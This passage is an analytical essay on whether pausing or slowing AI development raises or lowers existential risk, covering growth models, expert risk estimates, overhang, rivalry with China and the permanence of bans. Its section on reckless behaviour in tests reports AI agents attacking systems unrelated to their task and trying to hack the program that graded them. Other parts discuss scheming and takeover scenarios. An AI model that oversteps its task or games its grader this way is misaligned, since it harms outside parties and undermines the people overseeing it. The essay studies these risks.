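In the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early reader asked what would happen if growth halted for a thousand years. In the model, the hazard rate would stay constant and the cumulative risk would keep rising. The reader expected the hazard rate to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The reader also considered the opposite case, a leap straight to the end of growth. In the model, this was almost perfectly safe, but it seemed very dangerous to the reader, since somebody would have to try all the new technologies at once.

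The results in both examples depend heavily on the split between state and transition risk. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives rough numbers for these risks. A speech by the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), cites Ord's estimate of a 17% chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. About 10 points come from AI and 3 from engineered pandemics, and much of that danger lies in technology that doesn't exist yet. Ord puts nuclear war and climate change at about 0.1% each. If these two were the only risks left during a halt, the hazard would be about 0.002% a year, and humanity would last 50,000 years on average. By Binder's rule, the wait in the example above would be 66 years.

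The true figure for a halt is probably higher, because dangerous abilities can spread after research stops. Leigh mentions researchers who recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000 in roughly six months. If a halt stopped new discoveries but existing methods kept getting cheaper, more people could do such work. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* similarly argues that companies would keep finding new uses for existing AI systems.

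The hazard could also fall without new technology. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, mainly because of treaties and the end of the Cold War. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year during a permanent halt, and diplomacy and better institutions lower it by 1% a year. The yearly hazards then sum to 0.1 over all time, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 9.5%, compared with 100% if the hazard stayed constant. Steady improvement is far from assured, since 12,000 warheads are still enough for a terrible war and several countries are adding to their arsenals. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that a halt makes catastrophe inevitable depends on the hazard never falling close to zero, which they assume rather than show.

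The danger of a halt also depends on whether the threat comes from knowledge or from things people have built. Countries can dismantle missiles during a halt, but some people would still know how to build them.

### Who turns wealth into safety?

David Thorstad thinks the existential risk Kuznets curve is among the best arguments for a time of perils that will end, but he doesn't find it convincing. He objected to Aschenbrenner's first version because it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technology. The 2024 version meets this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology.

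Thorstad's other objections still apply. Spending more on safety may not help if the necessary technology doesn't exist, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth, for example, could also push one towards it. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* noted that Aschenbrenner's early result relied on safety research lowering risk exponentially and quickly. Vaccine research may do that, but there is less reason to expect it of safety research on weapons whose owners want them to work.

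The value of reducing extinction risk also depends on how long the perilous period lasts. In one of Thorstad's examples, the risk of extinction is 20% per century until the world becomes safe, and 0.1% per century afterwards. If safety arrives after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 more centuries of human life. If it takes twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long. Supporters of acceleration could take this as a reason to hurry, since a shorter perilous period makes other efforts to reduce risk more valuable, but they would first have to show that faster growth shortens it.

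The most damaging objection is to the assumption that a single planner decides for the whole world. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Even India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's people, so a government that counted only its own citizens would ignore most of the benefit of making the world safer. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the fear of being conquered can make countries spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. If rivalry causes most of the risk and everyone's income doubles, countries may just spend the extra money on better weapons.

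Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. That is a fair reply for gradual growth, since even an imperfect government may do more for safety as its citizens get richer. It is less reassuring for AI that changes the world in a few years, because the planner in their model adjusts at once, while real governments can take years to pass a law. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that in a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to limit existential risk, faster growth raises the extinction hazard. Greater wealth wouldn't help in that case, because people would no longer decide how to spend it.

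### Why the result doesn't carry over to AI alone

In *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!), James Pethokoukis applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument to AI. He reasons that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. He concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, the faster schedule is no safer when ζ is 1 and more dangerous when ζ is above 1.

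He also moves from technology in general to a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result requires a balanced acceleration, in which vaccines, treaties and everything else that affects the hazard speed up together. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, the hazard starts at 1% a year and is proportional to A·x, where x now stands for protective policies and tools. These improve on their own schedule, so x falls in inverse proportion to the square of time. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total chance of catastrophe is about 2%. If technology is sped up to grow with time to the power 1.5 while protection stays on its old schedule, the chance is 17% within a century and 46% within a thousand years, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

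Faster AI might resemble either the balanced case or the unbalanced one. AI can help design vaccines and find security flaws, so it speeds up some defenses along with the dangers. But vaccines still need trials and factories, and arms treaties still need negotiators. Leigh argues that markets favor dangerous capability over defense, because a company can sell a more powerful model but earns little from a safeguard that protects everyone. He reads the January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as showing that growth can raise or lower risk, depending on how it affects protection.

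Differential progress, in Ord's sense, would deliberately change the balance by delaying the most dangerous technologies while defenses catch up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) grants that getting rich sooner may reduce the number of dangerous years, and adds that several years of selective delay could be quite valuable if transformative AI could arrive soon. Arguments against slowing all technology don't count against this kind of selective delay.

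An AI pause would leave most sources of wealth and safety in place. If incomes kept growing by 2% a year, people would be 22% richer after a ten-year pause, and they could spend the extra money on pandemic detection or AI safety. In the model, people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, so a pause would slow that increase only if AI would have made them richer still.

Accelerationists can answer that there would be no such growth without AI. A post titled *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that stopping AI would be like halting technology itself, because AI is becoming the source of nearly all growth. If so, a permanent ban would come close to the permanent stagnation that is fatal in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. One commenter replied that even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would rise above 5% a year as people adapted existing models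 to robotics and other uses. That forecast may be too high, but researchers could still use existing models under a ban on stronger ones. The claim that a pause is dangerous therefore depends on growth failing without more advanced AI and on the pause lasting long enough for that to matter.

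## How large the AI risk is and how much delay would lower it

Even someone who fears a future without advanced AI can have reason to delay it. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thought that if nobody ever built AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century, because of engineered pathogens, stagnation, falling birth rates and worsening institutions. On these figures, building AI is better than never building it. But he also argued that a short, carefully designed pause could make AI much safer without making collapse much more likely.

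Judging such a pause requires knowing how far the 20% would fall during it. Suppose superintelligence could be launched either today or in two years. At today's death rate, about 124 million people would die in those two years, and each percentage point of extinction risk again amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. The last column of the table counts only people alive today and assumes that AI would save all 124 million.

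| Risk if launched today | Risk in two years | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None | No |
| 50% | 49% | 82 million | No |
| 10% | 5% | 410 million | Yes |
| 2% | 1% | 82 million | No |

A 50% risk that research can't reduce may be a reason never to launch, but it is not a reason to delay the launch from 2026 to 2028. A 10% risk that halves in two years is a good reason to wait. Someone who also counts future generations would wait in every case except the one where the risk stays at 50%, unless the background hazard is above about 0.5% a year.

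The size of the risk still matters, because delay can't remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 1%, even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would reduce it by only one percentage point.

### Estimates of the danger

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate was about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Answers varied widely, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, makes the median sound like a shared view. The survey's organizers warned that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. People who know how to train a model may not know how to forecast its effects on the world.

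Researchers sound less worried about extinction when they aren't asked for a probability. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of written answers, in which researchers mostly raised social problems more immediate than extinction. This is consistent with the 5% estimate, since someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms they expect next year. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination and loss of privacy, but that complaint is about priorities and doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

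Forecasters with good records disagree widely about the size of the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The same year, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI. The estimates differ partly because people might survive a takeover. Both groups earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years, and success on those questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

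MacAskill and Lifland disagreed about stagnation in 2022, and they disagreed even more about AI. MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at 3%, and Lifland put it at 35%. Part of the gap again came from timelines. The risk if transformative AI arrives is more relevant to deciding whether to build it. Dividing each estimate by its author's probability that transformative AI arrives at all puts that risk at about 9% for MacAskill and 44% for Lifland.

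Lifland got his 35% by multiplying six probabilities, following a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

- 80% that AI able to plan and to outmaneuver people is feasible by 2100
- 85% that there are strong incentives to build it
- 75% that making it safe is much harder than making it look safe
- 90% that some systems then seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage
- 80% that they permanently disempower humanity
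- 95% that this is an existential catastrophe

Safety research would mainly lower the 75%. If it halved that number, the total would halve too.

Both men have since changed their views. MacAskill has changed his mind about AI timelines, which by itself would bring his estimate closer to 9%. Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027". His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, December 2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

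Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They base this on the argument that training doesn't let developers choose a system's goals, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would take the resources people need to live. In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, Soares put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 77%.

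The most discussed recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a world in which AI systems "call the shots" and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. His definition doesn't require extinction, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

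In an interview published by Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Assuming that a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built at full speed would have at least a 30% chance of taking over. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the risk over three years near 50% if the labs take no proactive steps. Christiano is therefore warning about the current path, and on his numbers caution could still do a lot to change the outcome.

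Some people building AI share the concern. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and says there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence (quoted in Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

Skeptics doubt different parts of this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct failures. Barnett focuses less on how likely AI is to take control than on how bad that would be in the long run, and he doubts that delay would make a takeover much less likely. His case for speed could therefore hold even if the probability of a takeover were fairly high.

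### Reckless behavior in tests

Until recently, these estimates relied mostly on theory. In 2026, several developers reported that their models had attacked outside computer systems during tests. In the case that alarmed Amodei most, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

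Anthropic had milder incidents of its own. Its September 2026 review, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", found that models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The review found no attempt at concealment in the cases it covered.

Optimists can point out that these failures did little damage and were discovered, so developers can study them and change how they train models. Pessimists answer that models that don't try to hide their behavior are the easy case. In a 2023 version of this dispute, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that success at making chatbots behave showed alignment was going fairly well. Others replied that training might produce AI that pleases the people with power over it while keeping different goals.

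The incidents show that AI sometimes does things people didn't ask for. They are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would seize power, because the agents were overdoing tasks that people had given them and had no evident long-term plans. But a superintelligence that overdid an ordinary task in the same way could still be dangerous. The incidents also make delay more valuable than it was in 2023, since researchers now have real failures to reproduce and try to fix.

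### What the extra time would be for

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), one of the few attempts to estimate it, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if international cooperation buys ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. If time alone explained the difference, the risk would fall by about 21% a year. The effect of time must be smaller, because the safer scenario also has more money, more political support and slower AI progress.

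*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out how a careful company with a lead of 1 to 12 months might use it. The company would keep improving its models, while monitoring them closely, until they could automate AI research and safety work. Then it would stop making them more capable and spend most of its lead on making them trustworthy. Researchers would look for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals, and would get the models to do as much safety work as possible. Finally, the company would hand the job of building the next models over to the current ones. Even if all this went to plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome", because a few months is so short.

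Like Bostrom, the roadmap favors a late pause, when researchers would have stronger models to study and to help them. Belrose made the stronger claim in *AI pause will likely backfire* that safety research can hardly advance without progress in capabilities. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to study and relied on philosophical argument and toy experiments. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers could study today's models during a pause. Some problems may still appear only in systems able to overpower people, and work on weaker models could not fully test solutions to them.

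A late pause carries the danger of working with highly capable models, and it may also be harder to impose. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, because better algorithms and more widely distributed hardware would make its development harder to control.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of making its successors safe. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, so the hope is that AI systems will find a better one as they rapidly improve. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" and doubts that a year or two would be enough time, even with those plans.

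People would have to check the results, at least until they had good reason to trust the models. Suppose that checking takes a fifth of the time in a safety project and AI does everything else ten times faster. The project then runs 3.6 times as fast, and it can never run more than five times as fast however good the AI becomes. The roadmap also predicts that beyond a certain point smarter models wouldn't speed up the work, because people would have to hold them back until they understood what the models had done.

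*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that there can be a need to slow down even if AI can do safety research quickly, which some people deny, because it still matters how long the AI systems have to do it. In the example above, a year's delay would give the project 3.6 years' worth of research instead of one. Fast AI research therefore makes each month of a well-timed pause more valuable, although fewer months may be needed.

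### Computing overhang

A pause could backfire by creating an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that developers could suddenly put to work when the pause ends. If the number of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, there would be about 11 times as many after two years. Companies might then jump straight to much stronger models without gaining experience from the ones in between.

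According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress follows only if developers can largely catch up to where they would have been, and if the limit ends suddenly or they evade it. A government could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit in small steps. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for earlier technologies that leapt ahead after a delay and found none. That is mildly reassuring, but few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on an input that gets cheaper while work on the technology has stopped.

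If a pause creates an overhang that speeds up later progress, this may cancel only part of the pause's benefit. Suppose a one-year pause delays superintelligence by only half a year, because faster progress afterwards cuts half a year from the final stretch of development. If safety research is twice as productive in that stretch, the pause adds a year of ordinary research but removes the equivalent of a year, so there is no net gain. If safety research is equally productive in both periods, the net gain is half a year of research.

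### Less careful developers

A pause can also change who builds superintelligence. Belrose predicted that a pause would drive the least cautious researchers to countries without one, or to illegal labs. Suppose a careful company could launch now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or pause and launch later with a 10% risk. If a careless rival's launch would carry a 40% risk, pausing lowers the total risk only if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of launching first.

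This is roughly why Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the idea that careful companies must stop on their own whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that is impossible, he wants the careful companies to pause together at the last moment, for as long as their joint lead allows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop on its own terms, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. Such a pause risks only part of the company's lead and might persuade others to join.

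### The China objection

The same problem arises between countries. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping is that authoritarian states might build AI first. How long the United States could safely slow down alone depends on its lead, which seems to be about half a year. A reader discussing Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* noted that an American model first beat the Epoch Capabilities Index score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October, in April. Abu Baker concludes that the United States would keep its lead if it slowed down for about a month.

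A US slowdown might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and that a slowdown would leave them less advanced algorithms and models to steal. To the extent that China's progress depends on America's, a US slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than its length suggests. The lead would shrink more if Chinese developers can keep advancing on their own.

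The risk of theft also weakens the argument for racing. Christiano thinks American labs are too insecure to keep a superintelligence from China, so if they race to build one, China might steal it. He told Patel that the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of that work, "I think they should stop that right now."

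Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models, for instance, might not lead to military domination. Racing could also cause the conflict it is meant to win. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat, whether or not the threat is real.

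The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a pause that China joins. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* says opponents keep describing a mutual pause as a unilateral one, when the real worries are that China might refuse or cheat. Carlsmith explains that cheating is hard to prevent because inspectors can count large clusters of chips but can't easily monitor research on algorithms. Better algorithms make any chips the inspectors missed more powerful, so a cheater needs less hidden hardware the longer an agreement lasts.

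### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes that the risks depend on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small" without a halt. He thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could make a large difference. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed.

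Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety research reduces the risk. If it removes half of the remaining risk every year, a 20% risk falls to 5% in two years and to 1% in a little over four. If it removes a tenth every year, the same reductions take 13 and 28 years. Bostrom's models of the best launch date depend on the same unknown rate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will succeed. That claim would be easier to believe if the remaining problems mostly required more care in work developers already know how to do, such as testing and monitoring. But Hubinger, who works for Amodei's company, says there is no plan yet for superintelligence, and a missing scientific idea might take two years to find or thirty. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgment rather than a measurement, but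 a government that wants a very low risk has more to lose by overestimating the speed of research than by underestimating it.

The slowdowns proposed so far are short even by Amodei's standard. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would delay the automation of most white-collar work by about four weeks if the wait lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, those four weeks would lower a 20% risk by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stricter measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They expect the cap to gain about a year, which would lower the risk by two points on the same assumption, and they say a year is most likely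 too little to prevent a takeover.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. The comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing on the way. If slowing AI development lets researchers recognize the danger in time to avoid it, the slowdown reduces the risk, though one as small as the driver's would hardly be enough.

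Lifland wants an international agreement to slow AI because a lead of half a year is too short for many years of safety work. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The world would lose little growth from Amodei's one or two years of delay, even if AI turned out to be the only source of growth. It would lose far more under an agreement that has to last for decades, and governments would have much longer to get used to living without AI.

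## Whether a pause or licensing regime would become permanent

Matthew Barnett, who argues that AI should be developed faster for the sake of people alive today, also made the best-known argument that a pause might outlast the reasons for it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the 2023 debate on pausing AI, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause.

Barnett uses "indefinite pause" to mean legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This would include a ban that governments lifted after fifteen years, so the chance of permanent stagnation must be lower than his estimate for an indefinite pause. He writes that he doesn't find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build AI.

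A longtermist needs to know the chance that a pause never ends. By the earlier arithmetic, a pause that halves a 20% risk from AI is worthwhile if that chance is below 11%, while one that cuts the risk only to 19% is worthwhile if the chance is below 1.2%. If a pause has a 40% chance of becoming indefinite in Barnett's sense, and one in ten indefinite pauses never ends, the chance of permanence is 4%. At that level, the first pause would be worthwhile but the second would not.

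### Three routes to an indefinite pause

Barnett describes three ways restrictions on AI could become permanent. Governments could ban advanced AI outright because people fear it, as they fear human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody can build it, which he compares to the treatment of nuclear power in the United States.

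A licensing regime could become a ban in this last way, yet Barnett is sympathetic to requiring licenses for deploying powerful AI. He would also consider requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance. He objects to rules that regulators can tighten without limit, so he would presumably want a license that a careful company can get.

### Why governments might not restart

A pause might last partly because nobody can prove an AI system safe. Barnett points out that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that any company could supply proof within decades if the law demanded it.

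That is a good argument against demanding proof, but governments can set a lower standard. Drug regulators approve medicines that harm some patients if the evidence suggests the benefits are greater. A regulator could likewise approve an AI system once the estimated risk of catastrophe fell below some limit. The estimate would be hard to make. Lifland expects contested judgment calls over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

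One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested approving specific kinds of AI as experts find them safe, and restricting the rest for as long as necessary. Under such a system, AI development would restart gradually. Useful systems could reach the public one at a time, although the most powerful might stay restricted for a very long time.

Barnett's second reason is that other people would adopt the pause for their own purposes. Workers might defend it to protect their jobs, and others might prefer the world as it is. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 supports this argument. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passes AI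 legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people". No research result could settle whether a law ensures prosperity, even if safety researchers one day agreed that a model was safe.

The third reason a pause might become permanent is that governments may be afraid to end it. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the jump in AI capabilities when development resumed could be larger with each year of waiting. Barnett thinks governments might respond by repeatedly extending the pause or by lifting it very slowly. Lifting it slowly would reduce the risk of a sudden jump, so this argument is a better reason to expect a long pause than a permanent one.

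Carlsmith adds a reason that a pause could become permanent, which applies especially to treaties. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. Countries can agree to halt without showing one another much. Approving a new model together might require their inspectors to see its algorithms, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Negotiators therefore have a reason to agree on the halt first and leave the rules for restarting until later. If they never agree on those rules, the treaty will have no procedure for ending the pause.

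### Would a long pause need a police state?

Barnett argues that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a world government with a global police force. He compares enforcing a pause to eliminating tax havens. Governments have tried repeatedly to do that, but small countries keep their tax havens because they bring in money, and a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more.

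A ban would become harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Barnett estimated in 2023 that the computation needed to train a human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million at that year's prices. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, prices would return to their old level within about 7 to 10 years. Algorithms improve even faster. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $100,000 in ten years. To stop this progress in algorithms, governments would have to police small experiments and the exchange of ideas among researchers.

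These trends might slow during a pause, because companies made that progress while free to hire, publish and spend, and because governments can watch the few factories that make advanced chips. Carlsmith considers this supply chain a significant source of leverage, although better algorithms would gradually weaken that leverage. Barnett's claim is therefore doubtful for a ten-year pause and much more plausible for a fifty-year one.

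One commenter replied to Barnett that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would rather give up the pause than live under it. Barnett answered that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies and that governments have grown enormously over two centuries. His answer shows that oppressive states are common, but not that rival states would merge into one, or do so to deny themselves a technology.

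The objection also weakens the case that a pause would be permanent. If a lasting pause needs a world police state and governments refuse to build one, the pause will fail within a few decades and somebody will develop AI. That might be bad, because a reckless developer in a country that cheated could succeed first, but the world would not stagnate for lack of AI. Someone who fears that a pause would cause permanent stagnation has to think such a state is fairly likely, as Thiel seems to.

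If such a state came about, ending the pause might not undo the harm. Barnett notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans more than three decades after reunification. Habits of surveillance and distrust could persist in the same way after governments allowed AI again.

### How earlier restrictions ended

Barnett sorts past moratoriums into some that ended quickly and others that turned into lasting bans.

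| Restriction | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined genes from different species | They resumed most work in 1975, and US guidelines followed in 1976 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government stopped funding work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | It resumed funding in December 2017, with a new review process |
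| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated | Testing resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground |
| Human cloning, from 1997, and germline editing | Many countries banned cloning people, or changing genes that children inherit | Most of the bans remain |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The government shut the seven oldest reactors for three months | They never reopened, and the last German reactor closed in 2023 |
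| US reactor licensing, from the 1970s | Companies may build reactors if they get a license | Capacity has been roughly flat since 1990 |

The history only partly fits Barnett's account. He presents the 1963 treaty as the 1958 test moratorium written into law, but the moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The following month it exploded the largest bomb in history. The treaty that lasted was weaker than the moratorium because it allowed underground tests, so countries could keep improving their weapons. The case suggests that rival powers may abandon a strict pause within a few years, and that they will accept a permanent ban more readily if they have to give up little.

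Germany's pause on nuclear power became permanent. Days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Angela Merkel's government ordered a three-month shutdown of reactors, and by that summer parliament had voted to give up nuclear power. But Germany had already decided on a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel had postponed it only in late 2010. The pause returned the country to a policy that many voters had wanted for decades. AI has no comparable history, although a disaster could quickly create strong opposition to it.

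American nuclear reactors show how a licensing regime can come close to a ban. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of two reactors in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. Regulation only partly explains the gap. After 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs rose so much that many companies cancelled reactors they already had permission to build. The two Georgia reactors cost more than twice the original estimate. Congress and the White House have since pushed the commission to work faster, so the restrictions can be loosened, but this took more than forty years.

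The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 wanted to get back to work. They called a conference for the following February, and they could test whether their experiments were as dangerous as they had feared. The government relaxed its guidelines as the evidence grew more reassuring. In the gain-of-function case, officials had the specific task of writing a policy for reviewing risky experiments, which took them three years. But a moratorium can return after it ends. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had replaced the policy.

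Opponents of human cloning, in contrast, mostly object to the practice itself. Evidence that it had become safe might not change their minds, and few people want a clone badly enough to campaign for one. The German reactors had owners who wanted to run them, but most voters wanted them closed, and other power stations could supply the electricity.

These cases suggest that a restriction is more likely to end if people object to a risk that research can reduce, and if somebody influential wants the technology back. Many supporters of an AI pause object to a risk of that kind, but others have moral or economic objections that no safety test would address. Six cases are too few to estimate a probability, especially since Barnett chose them as illustrations rather than as a representative sample.

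### Whether AI's commercial value makes it different

AI is worth far more to companies than cloning ever was. This should make a permanent ban less likely, because investors, software companies and eventually patients would campaign to lift it. In a small example from genetic testing, the US Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe in 2013 to stop selling its health reports. The company had customers waiting, gathered the evidence the agency wanted, and received its first approval in 2015. Barnett counts this as a moratorium that ended quickly.

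A large, profitable industry can still lose to determined voters, as nuclear power did in Germany, where it supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010. The reactors' owners sued over the phase-out, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion, but the phase-out went ahead.

German households noticed little difference when the country closed its nuclear reactors, except perhaps in their bills, because electricity from a gas plant is just as useful. Transformative AI would have no such substitute if, as the stagnation argument claims, it is the only way to keep growth going. A country that gave it up would then fall further behind any country that didn't, and its citizens could see what they were missing.

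The more AI would do for growth, the stronger the pressure would be to lift a ban. The stagnation argument's premise that AI is the only cure for stagnation therefore undermines its premise that a ban would be permanent. The exception is a ban that every country joins and enforces, because people would then have no richer country to compare their own with. Such a ban would also have to withstand cheating, which Barnett himself argues would be enormously profitable.

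### Would investors come back?

Even if governments lifted a pause, companies might not be able to pick up where they had stopped. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong essay of 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argued that AI progress depends on an investment boom that a pause would end. On this account, AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and by growth in spending. Spending growth depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment, and investors who lost confidence would be hard to win back. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up.

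Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk, and so treats the possibility of a failed restart after a pause as a reason to go ahead now. The argument requires only that lenders be nervous, not a hostile government or a surveillance state, which makes it more plausible than some of Barnett's mechanisms.

But the mechanism points to a long delay rather than a permanent halt. Suppose developers need 100 times more computing power than they have today. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, they will have it in about four years. If spending stays flat and only the price of computing improves, halving every two to three years, it will take 13 to 20 years. An AI winter would therefore delay progress by a decade or more, which would be a great loss to people who are old or ill now but would hardly matter on the impersonal view.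 The delay would be longer if chips also stopped improving, which is possible because the AI boom pays for much of the research that improves them.

Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and the field recovered both times, which is some reason to think it would also recover from a pause. Those collapses followed years of disappointing results, whereas investors after a pause would know that the technology worked, and companies could keep selling their existing models in the meantime. But investors might fear a second pause and demand higher returns to cover the risk. American utilities were similarly reluctant to order reactors long after it had become possible to do so.

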